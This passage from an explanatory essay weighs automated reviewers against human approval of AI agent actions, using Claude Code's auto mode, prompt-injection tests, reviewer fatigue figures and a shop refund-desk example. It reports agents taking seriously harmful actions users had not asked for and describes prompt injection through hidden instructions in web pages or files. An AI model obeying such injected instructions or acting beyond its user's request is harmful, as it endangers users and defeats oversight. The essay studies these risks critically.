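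Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may do riskier work.

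Prompt injection is a separate danger, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios, 10 times each, and no attack succeeded against its three current models in auto mode. By the rule of three, 720 independent tests with no successful attacks would put the true success rate below about 0.4%. However, the 10 attempts at each scenario are likely to have the same result. If they count as one test, the limit rises to about 4%.

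The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in his post on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

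Critics of automated supervision also worry about responsibility. When software approves a harmful action, no person has judged that action, and the user may never have chosen the default setting. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that commercial agents often offer only two options: frequent prompts, or an automatic reviewer that users may have little or no control over. Anthropic does let users add rules and exceptions, and lets administrators switch auto mode off. At the refund desk, a named manager could answer for the limits, the choice of reviewing model and the errors it misses, but would not have decided any particular refund.

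The stricter alternative is to give an agent only as much freedom as people can supervise. At 33 seconds per decision, one reviewer could check about 760 refunds in seven hours without a break, so the shop would have to hire a second reviewer or slow the agent down. Even then, tired reviewers would miss errors. This policy protects customers only if the shop also gives reviewers the case history and enough time, and tests them regularly.

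The two sides partly disagree about whether people are bad at this work or have had bad tools for it. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 76% with the best screen. These rates are not directly comparable, because half of the requests in Hossain's study were unsafe, which would keep anyone alert. Still, they suggest that people can do better than Anthropic's low figure.

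The sources disagree less in practice than they first appear to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* supports automated checks of anything that needs no judgement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should decide the clear cases and, when it lacks evidence, send the case to a person and explain what is missing.

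People could also approve a plan instead of each action, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than individual commands. But some experienced developers assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes. If the shop's staff approve plans, software still has to check that each payment matches the approved plan.
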